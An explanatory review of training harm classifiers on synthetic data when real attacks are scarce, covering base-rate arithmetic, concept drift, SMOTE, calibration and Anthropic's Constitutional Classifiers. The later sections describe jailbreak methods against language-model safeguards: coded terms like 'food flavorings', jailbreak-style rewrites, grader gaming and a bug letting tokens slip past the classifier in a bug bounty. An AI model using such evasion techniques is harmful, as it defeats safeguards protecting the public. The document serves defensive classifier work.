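# Training harm classifiers on synthetic examples when real attacks are rare

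## Why real attacks are scarce and what that does to a classifier

A harm classifier is a model that scores how likely an input, output or action is to belong to a defined class of harm. Its operator sets a threshold, and the system blocks anything that scores above it or holds it for human review. A bank's fraud filter, for example, scores each card payment using details such as the amount, the merchant and the customer's past spending. A network intrusion detector scores connections or log entries on a computer system. Some detectors look for signatures of known attacks, and others look for anything unusual. Language-model safeguards, which are newer, scan messages between a user and a chatbot and flag harmful ones, such as a request for help with a nerve agent.

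Most harm classifiers learn from labelled examples, and attacks are scarce while harmless examples are plentiful. A builder may have only a few dozen attacks of the kind that matters most, or none, and so creates synthetic ones. A synthetic example is a training example that comes from a procedure or a model rather than from a real user or attacker. The simplest procedure is interpolation, which creates a new attack somewhere between two known ones, as the widely used SMOTE algorithm does. A builder can also write rules for what counts as harmful and have a language model generate examples that fit them. Another method is to run a program that searches for inputs that fool the current classifier, then add those inputs to the training set. Whether a classifier trained on synthetic attacks will catch real ones depends a good deal on why the real ones were missing.

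### Why the examples are missing

Real examples are scarce mostly because attacks are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for a related problem, finding users in distress among ordinary traffic. About 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% showed signs of suicidal thinking. At 0.01%, a reviewer reading messages at random would have to read about 10,000 to find one. Safety training adds to the shortage. As Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, the better it works, the fewer harmful outputs a model produces, which leaves fewer examples for training the classifier that should catch the remaining ones.

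Attacks that succeed also tend to stay hidden. A builder's collection of known attacks includes only those that somebody noticed. The rest remain in the logs with the harmless traffic, and a classifier trained on those logs learns to treat them as harmless. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) describes attackers who deliberately evade detection by probing a deployed classifier to see how it behaves, then crafting attacks it will miss. Clumsy attacks are therefore probably overrepresented among the known ones.

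Classifier builders are legally barred from holding some examples at all, most clearly images of child sexual abuse. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) acknowledged that criminal liability for creating or possessing such images kept developers from safety-testing their models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, most companies relied on "indirect and imperfect methods" instead. Generating the images doesn't avoid the ban, because UK law covers AI-generated ones too. Parliament has since created a narrow exception. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet explains that a minister can now permit chosen organisations to possess image generators made for abuse material, for purposes such as testing. Some US states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing, but Tech Policy Press' *How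 Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* noted that these exemptions give no protection from stricter federal law. The debate in both countries has been about testing image generators, but the same possession offences apply to a classifier builder who wants training images.

Secrecy can also limit access to real examples. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. The agency had to keep some of its information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they could not simply pool real conversations. They tested the classifier on hundreds of synthetic prompts instead.

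If a new model can do things that no earlier model could, nobody will have misused those abilities yet. Anthropic's report on ASL-3, its stricter tier of safeguards, described the possibility of AI helping individuals to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as "uncertain and not yet empirically established". A company in that position has to build its classifier without a record of real attacks.

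These reasons call for different responses. If attacks are merely rare, more traffic will eventually supply some. More traffic helps little when attacks are hidden, because whatever missed them before will probably miss them again. When an ability has no history of misuse, all the examples are synthetic, and there are no real attacks to compare them with.

### The base-rate calculation

Scarcity also distorts the numbers people use to judge a classifier. Suppose a safeguard screens 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are attacks, and it flags 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless exchanges. The base rate, the share of all traffic that is an attack, is 0.01%.

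| | Attacks | Harmless exchanges | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 90 | about 1,000 | about 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 998,900 | about 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the classifier flags, here 90%, and the miss rate is the remaining 10%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that it wrongly flags, here 0.1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks, here 90 out of about 1,090, or roughly 8%. Despite the high recall and low false positive rate, a reviewer will find about eleven harmless exchanges for every attack among the flagged items.

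Writing *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate,

precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

When *b* is tiny, the harmless term dominates. In this example, perfect recall would raise precision only from 8% to 9%, whereas cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise it to 47%. Accuracy is misleading here because a classifier that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time, while the safeguard in the table makes about 1,010 errors and is right 99.9% of the time.

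The argument is an old one in computer security. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrated it with a small installation that writes 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching about ten records. A detector with perfect recall needs a false positive rate of about 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering recall to 70% at the same false positive rate reduces that share only to 58%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson writes that by then "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". Axelsson had to assume the number of intrusions because real counts were hard to come by, but the conclusion does not depend much on that number. With ten times as many intrusions, five in six alarms would still be false at the 0.1% rate.

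The evidence for the remark about nobody caring was weaker. No one had run experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so Axelsson drew on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships. Those studies suggested that most operators have lost all trust in a device by the time half its alarms are false.

The same arithmetic applies to text classifiers. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text-safety service, estimated that if 1% of messages were harmful, only 18–36% of flags would be correct in three categories (social engineering, bullying and the recruitment of money mules). That 1% rate is a hundred times the base rate in the table above. The figures are probably too low for ordinary traffic, because the harmless test messages closely resembled harmful ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes safeguards trained on synthetic data that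 flag only 0.05% of production traffic. That is still 500 flags per million exchanges, and if 100 of those exchanges were attacks, at least 400 of the flags would be false alarms.

Test sets hide how many of a classifier's alerts would be false on real traffic, because a large share of their inputs are harmful. *Baszta* (2026), a study of Polish safety classifiers, cites an earlier paper's finding that two detectors had precision of only 11.4% and 31.6% on real user traffic, where a few percent of inputs were harmful. Broad detectors that raise many alerts do well on *Baszta*'s own two test sets. One is 43.7% harmful, and the other is 100% harmful, so no detector can produce a false positive on it.

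Anthropic tested its nuclear classifier on a synthetic set enriched in this way. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Those figures are consistent only if nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, which leaves at most about 270 harmless ones out of the "hundreds" that Anthropic generated. A classifier with a 1% false positive rate would flag none of 270 harmless prompts about one time in fifteen. At a base rate of one harmful prompt in 10,000, fewer than one in a hundred of that classifier's flags would be correct. Anthropic judged that its classifier performed well on live traffic, but zero false positives on a few hundred synthetic prompts is weak evidence of how it would perform on millions of real ones.

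Recall is even harder to measure, because measuring it requires attacks. A builder whose classifier catches all ten of ten real attacks has not learnt much, since a classifier with 74% recall would do the same about one time in twenty. If the ten came from one group using one trick, they give no information about any other trick. This is a problem of coverage, the extent to which the examples include the kinds of attack that real attackers use. Poor coverage leads to blind spots, which are kinds of real attack that the classifier consistently misses, however good its average score.

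### What can change between training and use

The traffic that a classifier meets will differ from the examples it learnt from. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, separates the possible differences with the help of Bayes' theorem, which for an input *x* reads

P(attack | *x*) = P(attack) × p(*x* | attack) / p(*x*)

P(attack) is the base rate, p(*x* | attack) is the distribution of inputs among attacks, and p(*x* | harmless) is the distribution among harmless traffic. The classifier estimates P(attack | *x*), the probability that input *x* is an attack. The share of attacks can change, and so can the mix of inputs within either class or what separates an attack from a harmless input.

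If only the share of attacks changes, recall and the false positive rate stay the same, but precision and calibration change. Calibration is the agreement between a classifier's stated probabilities and how often the event occurs. For example, a classifier trained on a set that is half attacks might give an exchange a 99% probability of being an attack, which is odds of 99 to 1. In traffic with one attack for every 9,999 harmless exchanges, the same evidence yields odds of 99 to 9,999, or a probability of about 1%. The operator can correct for this with the same arithmetic or a new threshold, but not by adding synthetic attacks, which may take the training set even further from the real share. Either correction requires a decent estimate of the base rate, which counting flags does not provide. In the worked example, there were about 1,090 flags for 100 attacks, so an operator who treated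 every flag as an attack would overstate the threat elevenfold.

Soon after the nuclear classifier was deployed, the mix of inputs changed. Events in the Middle East had prompted people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A model that summarised many flagged conversations together then correctly identified these as harmless. Synthetic data can help most with this kind of change. A builder can generate thousands of conversations about arms-control talks or missile strikes and label them harmless. These are called hard negatives, which are harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. The builder can also generate attacks in a new language or file format. But the builder has to think of the gap first, and Anthropic concluded that real conversations often fall into grey areas that are hard to capture with synthetic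 data.

The correct label for an input can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues found attackers instructing a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". Once people use that code, a reply about flavourings is somewhat less likely to be harmless. An operator can also change which inputs count as harmful by rewriting its policy. Synthetic examples that follow the old rule train the classifier to keep applying it, and adding more of them makes the classifier more confident in outdated labels. Synthetic examples become useful after a person has discovered the trick and changed the rule, because a language model can then write many new examples much faster than attackers will supply them.

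Concept drift is a change over time in the data, or in what separates attacks from harmless traffic, that makes a trained classifier worse. It can be sudden, as when someone publishes a new method of attack, or gradual, and old patterns can return. Some researchers reserve the term "real" drift for a change in P(attack | *x*) and call a change in the distribution of inputs "virtual" drift. Žliobaitė sees little practical point in the distinction because the terms in the formula affect one another. But it matters when deciding whether to generate more data, because new examples labeled under the existing rule can fill a gap in the inputs but cannot correct a rule that is out of date.

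### How far the comparison with fraud and intrusion holds

People working on fraud and intrusion detection have dealt with rare attacks for much longer than those working on language-model safeguards, and much of what they learned carries over. Axelsson's base-rate arithmetic, for example, applies to any rare class, regardless of the classifier's input.

Attackers also adapt to the classifier they face, which Sethi and Kantardzic call adversarial drift. Only the malicious class changes, and it changes in ways meant to make the particular classifier in use fail. Deploying a classifier can therefore make synthetic attacks outdated, even if they resembled real attacks beforehand. In the worst case, an attacker learns enough to imitate harmless traffic perfectly. Retraining on the same features then cannot help, and the defender has to find new ones to measure. Anthropic's researchers expect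 similar behaviour from people who write jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a language model's safeguards.

The comparison with card fraud is weaker for the classifier's input. A card payment is a short row of fields, so a point halfway between two fraudulent payments is at least a possible payment, but two sentences have no such midpoint. Signs of harm in free text may also have no fixed place. In 2026 OpenAI described signs of risk that are subtle, scattered over several messages, or buried in an otherwise ordinary conversation. A classifier that scores one message at a time could miss such a case even if its training data contained every word.

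Confirmed harms are also much scarcer than confirmed card fraud. Cardholders report charges they don't recognise, so a bank eventually learns which of its payments were fraudulent in many cases, though often weeks late. When a chatbot helps someone make a weapon, the only person who knows has no reason to report it. For some harms, the correct label is also a matter of judgement. OpenAI had psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians rate whether a model's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, and they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. They rated replies rather than users' messages, but a classifier's labels come from the same sort of judgement. If experts disagree on about one case in four, it is not very clear what a precision of 95% would mean.

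## Oversampling the attacks already collected

A builder who has recorded only a few dozen attacks can oversample them, which means increasing their share of the training set. The simplest way is to copy them, but copies add no variety. A decision tree, which sorts records through yes-or-no splits, tends to draw a small box around each copied attack and treat everything outside the boxes as harmless. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, proposed placing new attacks between the known ones instead, so that the tree draws larger boxes. SMOTE stands for "synthetic minority over-sampling technique", where the minority is the rarer class. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, counted more than 34,000 works that cite the 2002 paper.

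### How SMOTE places a new attack

SMOTE treats each record as a point whose coordinates are its fields, such as the amount and the time of a payment. To make one synthetic attack, the program follows these steps:

1. Pick a known attack, *x*.
2. Find its *k* nearest neighbours among the other known attacks, by straight-line distance. The usual setting is *k* = 5.
3. Choose one of those neighbours at random, *y*.
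4. Draw a random weight *w* between 0 and 1.
5. Place a new point at *x* + *w*(*y* − *x*) and label it an attack.

For example, the program might combine the attack (2, 4) with its neighbour (6, 8), using a weight of 0.25. The difference between them is (4, 4), and adding a quarter of that, (1, 1), to the first attack gives the new attack (3, 5). The program repeats this until attacks make up the share of the training set that the builder wants, often half.

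None of these steps uses the harmless records, so SMOTE labels any point it creates between two attacks as an attack, which can be wrong. In card fraud, for example, thieves often test a stolen card with a charge of about a dollar before making larger purchases. If one known fraud is a 1-dollar test and another is a 900-dollar purchase, a weight of 0.5 yields a payment of about 450 dollars. That amount is typical of neither fraud, and many honest customers spend it, so the new example mostly trains the classifier to flag honest payments.

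The nearest-neighbour rule should prevent this when there are enough attacks of each kind, because a test charge will usually have other test charges around it. SMOTE is least reliable when attacks are scarcest, because a fraud's neighbours then include frauds of the other kind. With three test charges and three large purchases, every fraud has all five others as its neighbours, and 60% of the synthetic frauds will mix the two kinds.

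Real frauds seem to come in separate kinds. *EmDT* (Kuo and Motsch, 2026) projected the 492 frauds in a public set of European card payments onto two dimensions and found three distinct clusters. Such projections can exaggerate the gaps between clusters, so this is only suggestive evidence. Training a generator on each cluster separately raised a fraud classifier's F1 score from 0.829 to 0.849, but that gain is smaller than the variation between runs. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

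SMOTE also cannot interpolate between categories, such as the merchant types "petrol station" and "jeweller". Extensions of SMOTE use the most common category among the neighbours instead, but that merchant type may not suit the interpolated amount.

### Variants and learned generators

Most later versions of SMOTE change which attacks are used to generate synthetic points. Borderline-SMOTE finds each attack's nearest neighbours among all the training examples and counts how many are harmless. If at least half are harmless, but not all, it treats the attack as close to the border between the classes and generates synthetic points from it. If all are harmless, it treats the attack as noise and generates none from it, though the attack stays in the training set. A second version of Borderline-SMOTE also interpolates towards harmless neighbours, but no more than halfway.

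ADASYN (adaptive synthetic sampling) generates synthetic points from every attack that has harmless neighbours, and generates more for attacks with more of these neighbours. An attack surrounded entirely by harmless traffic gets the most synthetic points from ADASYN and none from Borderline-SMOTE. ADASYN is the worse choice if that attack is really a harmless record with the wrong label, because it multiplies the mistake. But if the attack is a skilled attacker's imitation of normal traffic, Borderline-SMOTE generates nothing from what may be the most informative example in the set.

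Other methods learn a model of the attacks and draw new ones from it. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two neural networks against each other, one to generate records and the other to tell them from real ones. *Modeling Tabular data using Conditional GAN* (2019) adapted GANs to tables in a system called CTGAN. When the values in a numeric column cluster around several peaks, CTGAN records each value as a peak plus a position within it. One-dollar and 900-dollar frauds could then belong to different peaks, which would make the generator less likely to produce amounts in between. During training, CTGAN also has the generator produce rows with a particular category, such as a rare merchant type, so that it learns uncommon values too. GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces nearly the same record repeatedly.

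Kuo and Motsch compared several of these methods on the card payments, 284,807 transactions from two days in September 2013. They trained on 60% of the data, used each method to double the number of frauds, and fitted XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees. Over ten runs, the average F1 score was 0.800 with no synthetic frauds, 0.834 with SMOTE and 0.805 with CTGAN. Two other learned generators, TVAE and TabDDPM, scored 0.820 and 0.816. SMOTE raised recall from 74.3% to 78.4%, which is about four more frauds caught out of the roughly 98 in the test data. Kuo and Motsch's own generator scored highest, at 0.849, but they had tuned it for the task and left TabDDPM on its default settings.

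It isn't very surprising that the older method beat CTGAN here. CTGAN is a neural network that had to learn what fraud looks like from about 295 examples, and a generator trained only on those examples has no further information about other frauds.

### Near-copies, missing edges and high dimensions

Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2026), in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?*, proved that when the number of neighbours *k* is fixed at its default of 5, SMOTE's synthetic points get very close to real ones as the number of known attacks grows. With more known attacks, each attack's five nearest neighbours are closer, so the segments along which SMOTE places synthetic points are shorter. The typical distance from a synthetic attack to the real attack it started from shrinks roughly in proportion to (*k*/*n*)^(1/*d*), where *n* is the number of known attacks and *d* is the number of fields.

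Because of that exponent, the factor depends heavily on the number of fields. With 500 attacks, it is 0.1 for two fields but 0.85 for the 29 fields that Kuo and Motsch used. Getting it down to 0.1 with 29 fields would take about 5 × 10²⁹ attacks. Real fields are often correlated, which makes the effective number of dimensions smaller, but near-copying is still mainly a concern for tables with few fields and many attacks. With many fields and few attacks, the segments are long and the synthetic points land far from any real point.

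SMOTE doesn't keep the original records private. Every synthetic point it creates lies on a straight line between two real attacks, and Intharah and colleagues describe a method by Ganev and colleagues that uses those lines to recover the real records. Given only synthetic data, the method recovered an average of 85% of the real minority-class records, with no false matches. Banks that want to pool fraud data therefore can't treat SMOTE's output as anonymous.

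Sakho and colleagues also proved that the density of synthetic points falls to zero at the edge of the attack class. Each synthetic point lies on a line segment between two real attacks, so none can fall outside the region the real attacks span. Few of these segments pass close to the edge, because most lead inwards.

The proof covers only a very thin band. For 100 attacks spread evenly through a three-dimensional ball, the band where the bound drops below the true density is about one twenty-billionth of the radius wide. But the bound is loose, and a direct calculation for a very small collection gives a much bigger effect. Suppose attacks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on a single measurement, and the builder has six of them, so that each is a neighbour of all the others. On average, 5% of real attacks will fall below 0.05, but only 1.1% of synthetic ones will.

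This gap matters when attackers try to evade the classifier. Sethi and Kantardzic describe an attacker who starts from a known fraud and makes it look a little more ordinary with each attempt. Such an attacker will stop soon after the fraud passes, probably at the edge of the known attacks or just beyond. SMOTE puts most of its new examples well inside that edge, where the classifier probably does well already. Borderline-SMOTE shifts them towards the edge, but it still starts only from known attacks.

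Sakho and colleagues tried a variant that scatters new points around each attack in all directions, including outwards. It had the best average score on their six hardest data sets, but on card fraud it did worse than no oversampling. Scattering points outwards covers a wider region, but part of that region may contain harmless traffic.

In high dimensions, even points between real attacks become unrealistic. When records have hundreds of fields, an attack's nearest neighbour may be hardly closer than any other attack, so *x* and *y* behave almost like two independent draws. Averaging independent draws reduces their spread. For a given weight *w*, the variance of each field is (1 − *w*)² + *w*² times the original, or two-thirds when averaged over all weights. The synthetic attacks therefore have the right average but are too alike and sit closer to the centre than real attacks do.

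Blagus and Lusa reported much the same in 2013, according to Intharah and colleagues. SMOTE left the class averages unchanged, reduced the variability and made the samples correlated. For most classifiers, it helped less than randomly discarding records from the majority class. This matters for text safeguards because many of them turn a message into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A program can interpolate between two such lists, but the result may not correspond to any message.

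### How the verdict depends on the metric

Whether SMOTE appears to work depends heavily on how the experimenter keeps score. One popular measure is the G-mean, the geometric mean of recall and the share of harmless traffic that the classifier correctly leaves alone:

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false positive rate))

The safeguard in the earlier worked example, with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, has a G-mean of 0.948. If its operator lowers the threshold so that recall rises to 95% and the false positive rate to 1%, the G-mean improves to 0.970. But at a base rate of 0.01%, precision falls from about 8% to under 1%, and reviewers face more than a hundred false alarms for every attack caught. The G-mean doesn't reflect this because it measures false alarms as a share of harmless traffic, which is enormous.

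PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, reflects those false alarms. To compute it, an evaluator sorts the test records by score, lowers the threshold from the top, and plots precision against recall at each step. The area is 1 if every attack ranks above every harmless record, and close to the base rate if the ranking is random. It depends only on the order of the scores, so moving the threshold can't improve it.

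Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no oversampling on 106 data sets, using six types of classifier on each, which makes 636 pairs.

| Measure | What it depends on | Pairs in which SMOTE did better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G-mean | Recall and false positive rate at one threshold | 83.5% |
| F1 | Recall and precision at one threshold | 61.8% |
| ROC-AUC | How often a random attack outranks a random harmless record | 49.7% |
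| PR-AUC | Precision across all levels of recall | 34.3% |

SMOTE looks clearly successful when judged by G-mean, but it lowers PR-AUC more often than it raises it. This is because training on a balanced set raises the scores of everything that resembles an attack. More records then cross the usual threshold of 0.5, which increases both recall and false positives but barely changes how the records are ranked. An operator can get the same effect by lowering the threshold. Intharah and colleagues tuned the threshold for a random forest and for gradient boosting, two strong classifiers built from many trees, and this beat SMOTE even on G-mean, by medians of 0.039 and 0.040.

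Older studies were more favourable to SMOTE, partly because they used weaker classifiers. Chawla and colleagues tested whether adding SMOTE improved on just discarding some of the majority class. On eight data sets, it raised their decision tree's ROC-AUC by between 0.001 and 0.008, even though they picked the best amount of oversampling for each set. György Kovács's 2019 benchmark of 85 oversampling methods reported larger gains over no oversampling, for example from 0.812 to 0.881 with a decision tree, but it did not include any of the strong tree ensembles.

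*To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?* (Elor and Averbuch-Elor, 2022) tested SMOTE with seven classifiers, including ensembles such as CatBoost, on 73 data sets and repeated each experiment seven times. SMOTE raised the average ROC-AUC of a small neural network from 0.673 to 0.804 and that of a decision tree from 0.790 to 0.808. CatBoost, the strongest classifier in the study, scored 0.889 without SMOTE and 0.887 with it. Even with SMOTE, the two weaker classifiers scored below CatBoost trained without synthetic data.

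In a 2026 study, Intharah and colleagues tried SMOTE with a tabular foundation model, a neural network already trained on millions of artificial tables. SMOTE lowered the model's PR-AUC by a median of 0.032. They also reran nine SMOTE variants, including ADASYN, on a common set of tasks with two strong classifiers, and none improved on the original SMOTE by more than 0.002 in median ROC-AUC or PR-AUC. In the papers that introduced new variants, the new method beat SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner, but about half of those studies chose their settings by looking at the test results.

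Most of those data sets are far less lopsided than attack data, so attack data could be an exception. Sakho and colleagues found that leaving the data alone was best on 11 of 13 data sets. When they removed minority records to make the imbalance more extreme, some forms of rebalancing began to help. But they highlight six data sets, chosen because at least one method beat leaving the data alone, and SMOTE did so on only three of them and did worse on the other three.

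One of the six was the same set of card payments that Kuo and Motsch used. With a random forest, PR-AUC was 0.776 with no rebalancing, 0.773 with SMOTE, 0.757 with CTGAN and 0.787 with duplicated frauds. SMOTE's advantage in the F1 comparison did not appear here. The metric may not be the only reason, because the two experiments also used different classifiers and amounts of oversampling. Still, SMOTE will probably not help much on data like these.

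All these benchmarks hold out records at random, so the test attacks resemble the training attacks. They don't measure whether interpolation helps against attacks that appear later. Intharah and colleagues read 110 papers that applied SMOTE or similar methods to practical problems, and none tracked its classifier's performance over time or reported results from actual use.

### Scores that are too good

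Many published results for SMOTE are wrong because the researchers oversampled the whole data set before splitting it into training and test sets. Some synthetic training attacks then lie between a training attack and a test attack, so the training set contains partial copies of the test set. *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025) identifies oversampling before the split as the most common flaw in research on card fraud. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of applied papers make this mistake. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a benchmark on customers who cancel their phone contracts, found that SMOTE inflated results in this way but class weights did not, since weighting creates no new records. Splitting first and oversampling only the training set avoids the problem.

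Even with a correct split, the classifier may learn to recognise synthetic records instead of attacks. Boudegzdame, Sedki and colleagues ran into this problem when predicting which hospital patients were at risk of bleeding from their medicines (*SMOTE: Are We Learning to Classify or to Detect Synthetic Data?*, 2024). Only 3.47% were at risk. After oversampling, the model reached an F1 score of 90% on the training data but did poorly on the original records.

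They then trained the same kind of network to tell real at-risk patients from synthetic ones. Its ROC-AUC was 0.97 for each of SMOTE, Borderline-SMOTE and ADASYN, while guessing would score 0.5. One giveaway was the number of drug codes, which averaged about 35 for real patients and about 20 for SMOTE's. Some synthetic prescriptions may also have combined drugs that doctors never give together.

Balancing a set like this one makes about 96% of the positive examples synthetic, so looking synthetic becomes a strong shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in training but has nothing to do with what the label means. The experiment shows that the shortcut was available but doesn't quite prove that the first model relied on it, and the published figures come from one medical data set with many yes-or-no fields. Still, the test is easy for any builder to run. If a simple classifier can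 separate real attacks from synthetic ones, the harm classifier probably can too.

### Correcting the probabilities

Oversampling also makes a classifier's probabilities too high, because they reflect the artificial share of attacks in training. The general correction follows from Bayes' theorem in its odds form. Let *b* be the real base rate, *t* the share of attacks in the training set, and *L* the ratio p(*x* | attack) / p(*x* | harmless), which measures how strongly the input *x* points to an attack. A well-fitted classifier gives a score *s* such that

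*s* / (1 − *s*) = *t* / (1 − *t*) × *L*

The real probability *p* obeys the same equation with the real base rate:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *b* / (1 − *b*) × *L*

Dividing the second equation by the first removes *L*:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *s* / (1 − *s*) × [*b* / (1 − *b*)] ÷ [*t* / (1 − *t*)]

In a balanced training set, *t* is one half, so the last bracket equals 1. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If the real base rate is 0.1%, the corrected odds are 9 × 0.001 / 0.999, or about 0.009, which is a probability of about 0.9%. A score of 0.5 corrects to exactly the base rate, 0.1%. An operator who keeps the standard threshold of 0.5 after balancing therefore flags everything with at least a 0.1% chance of being an attack, which explains the extra recall and false alarms.

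The derivation assumes that *L* is the same in training as in real traffic, so the attacks in the training set must look like real attacks and the harmless records like real harmless traffic, with only their proportions changed. Random duplication and random discarding meet this condition on average. SMOTE does not, because it changes the distribution of attacks, putting too few at the edges and too many in the middle.

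In the example with six attacks on one measurement, synthetic attacks were about 4.5 times too rare below 0.05. The corrected odds there would be too low by about the same factor, while those in the centre would be almost 40% too high, so no single multiplier can fix both. The corrected score would be too low for inputs at the edge, where evasive attacks are likely to be.

Oversampling usually makes calibration worse. In the 636 comparisons by Intharah and colleagues, SMOTE worsened the Brier score 470 times. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Their review also found 14 medical studies that compared calibration with and without oversampling. Nine reported worse calibration with oversampling, four found no harm and one had mixed results. In simulations by Carriero and colleagues, which the review also covers,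 recalibrating afterwards did not always correct the problem.

### When to use class weights or a moved threshold

For a strong classifier that outputs a score, the first thing to try is training on the original data and then adjusting the threshold. Elor and Averbuch-Elor found that CatBoost's average F1 score was 0.444 at the default threshold of 0.5. SMOTE raised it to 0.529, and tuning the threshold without SMOTE raised it to 0.532. Tuning also lets the builder change the threshold later without retraining the model. Choosing a threshold for live traffic requires real data and weighing false alarms against missed attacks, whether or not the builder oversamples.

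Class weights are useful when the builder can't change the threshold, for example because older software returns only a yes or a no. A weight makes each mistake on an attack count as many times as the builder chooses. With 100 attacks among a million records, a weight of 9,999 gives the two classes equal influence. This has the same effect on the scores, in principle, as including each attack 9,999 times, so the correction above applies, with *t* set to one half. A smaller weight is often safer, because at 9,999 a single harmless record mislabeled as an attack counts as much as 9,999 correctly labeled harmless ones.

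Plain duplication is still useful for training neural networks, which learn from small batches of records. If 0.01% of records are attacks, only about one in forty batches of 256 records would contain any, and giving attacks more weight can't help when a batch has none. Duplicating attacks, or sampling them more often, puts some in every batch without inventing new records.

The case for SMOTE itself is now fairly narrow. It may be worth trying when the classifier has to be simple, the fields are mostly numeric, and there are enough known attacks for them to have neighbours of their own kind. Even then, the builder should compare it with weights and a tuned threshold, using PR-AUC on real attacks that were not used to make the synthetic ones. If the classifier is missing attacks because the builder has never collected any of that kind, neither reweighting nor interpolation is likely to help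 much, and the builder will need examples from another source.

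## Generating training examples from written rules

People building a classifier can often describe a kind of attack they have never seen. A language model can then turn the description into thousands of examples, including some that look nothing like the attacks already collected. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this method at Anthropic to guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. They call the written list of permitted and forbidden content a constitution. Their system was the predecessor of Constitutional Classifiers++.

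The main goal was to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. Someone without scientific training would need many of these answers to make a weapon, so a strategy that works on only one question is much less dangerous.

### From categories to a training set

The builders follow these steps:

1. **Write the categories.** The constitution for chemical weapons lists harmful categories, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as listing common medications or explaining the chemistry of baking. In the example from Anthropic's announcement, recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not.
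2. **Generate queries and answers.** A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic trained to be helpful but not to refuse, writes queries that span the categories. It then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. **Filter.** Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses or wanders off topic. Another model looks for refusals so that the builders can remove them. Otherwise a polite refusal could enter the training set labelled as a harmful answer.
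4. **Vary the language and style.** Programs translate and paraphrase the examples, change the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and rewrite queries in the style of known jailbreaks. They often combine several of these transformations. The wording changes but the label should stay correct.
5. **Add ordinary harmless text.** This came from outside contractors, because the researchers did not train on customers' conversations.
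6. **Train two classifiers.** One reads what the user sends and the other reads what the model writes back.

The researchers trained the classifiers from a model that had only learnt to predict text. Starting from a model with safety training made the classifiers worse. Such a model had already learnt to treat certain topics as harmful, and might flag any discussion of explosives when the constitution covered only chemical weapons.

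The output classifier has to decide while the answer is still appearing. After each token, which is a word or part of a word, it estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Let *y* be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and let *p*ₜ be the estimate after *t* tokens. Training then minimises

Σₜ [−*y* log *p*ₜ − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*ₜ)]

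plus a term that keeps the model good at predicting text. Every position carries the label of the complete answer, so the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer early. As training goes on, *p*ₜ gradually changes from the current estimate to the highest estimate so far, which matches how the system works in use, since one high score is enough to stop an answer. In a later test of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 117 answers had already given away harmful information by the time the output classifier stopped them.

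### The bug bounty

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by paying people to break it. With HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, they invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated. Participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report. A grading model compared each answer with one from an unguarded model, and an answer succeeded if it scored at least half as many points.

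The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, and submitted 113 reports. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions, and none answered all ten. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report answered more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports.

But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. A system that strict will stop many attacks simply because it refuses so much, so the bounty is weak evidence of how well a usable classifier would hold up. The payment rules also gave participants little reason to look for anything better once an answer had reached half the full detail.

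Many of the best reports took advantage of the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was almost harmless, and others got very long answers that scored points because of their length. One report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak depended on a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

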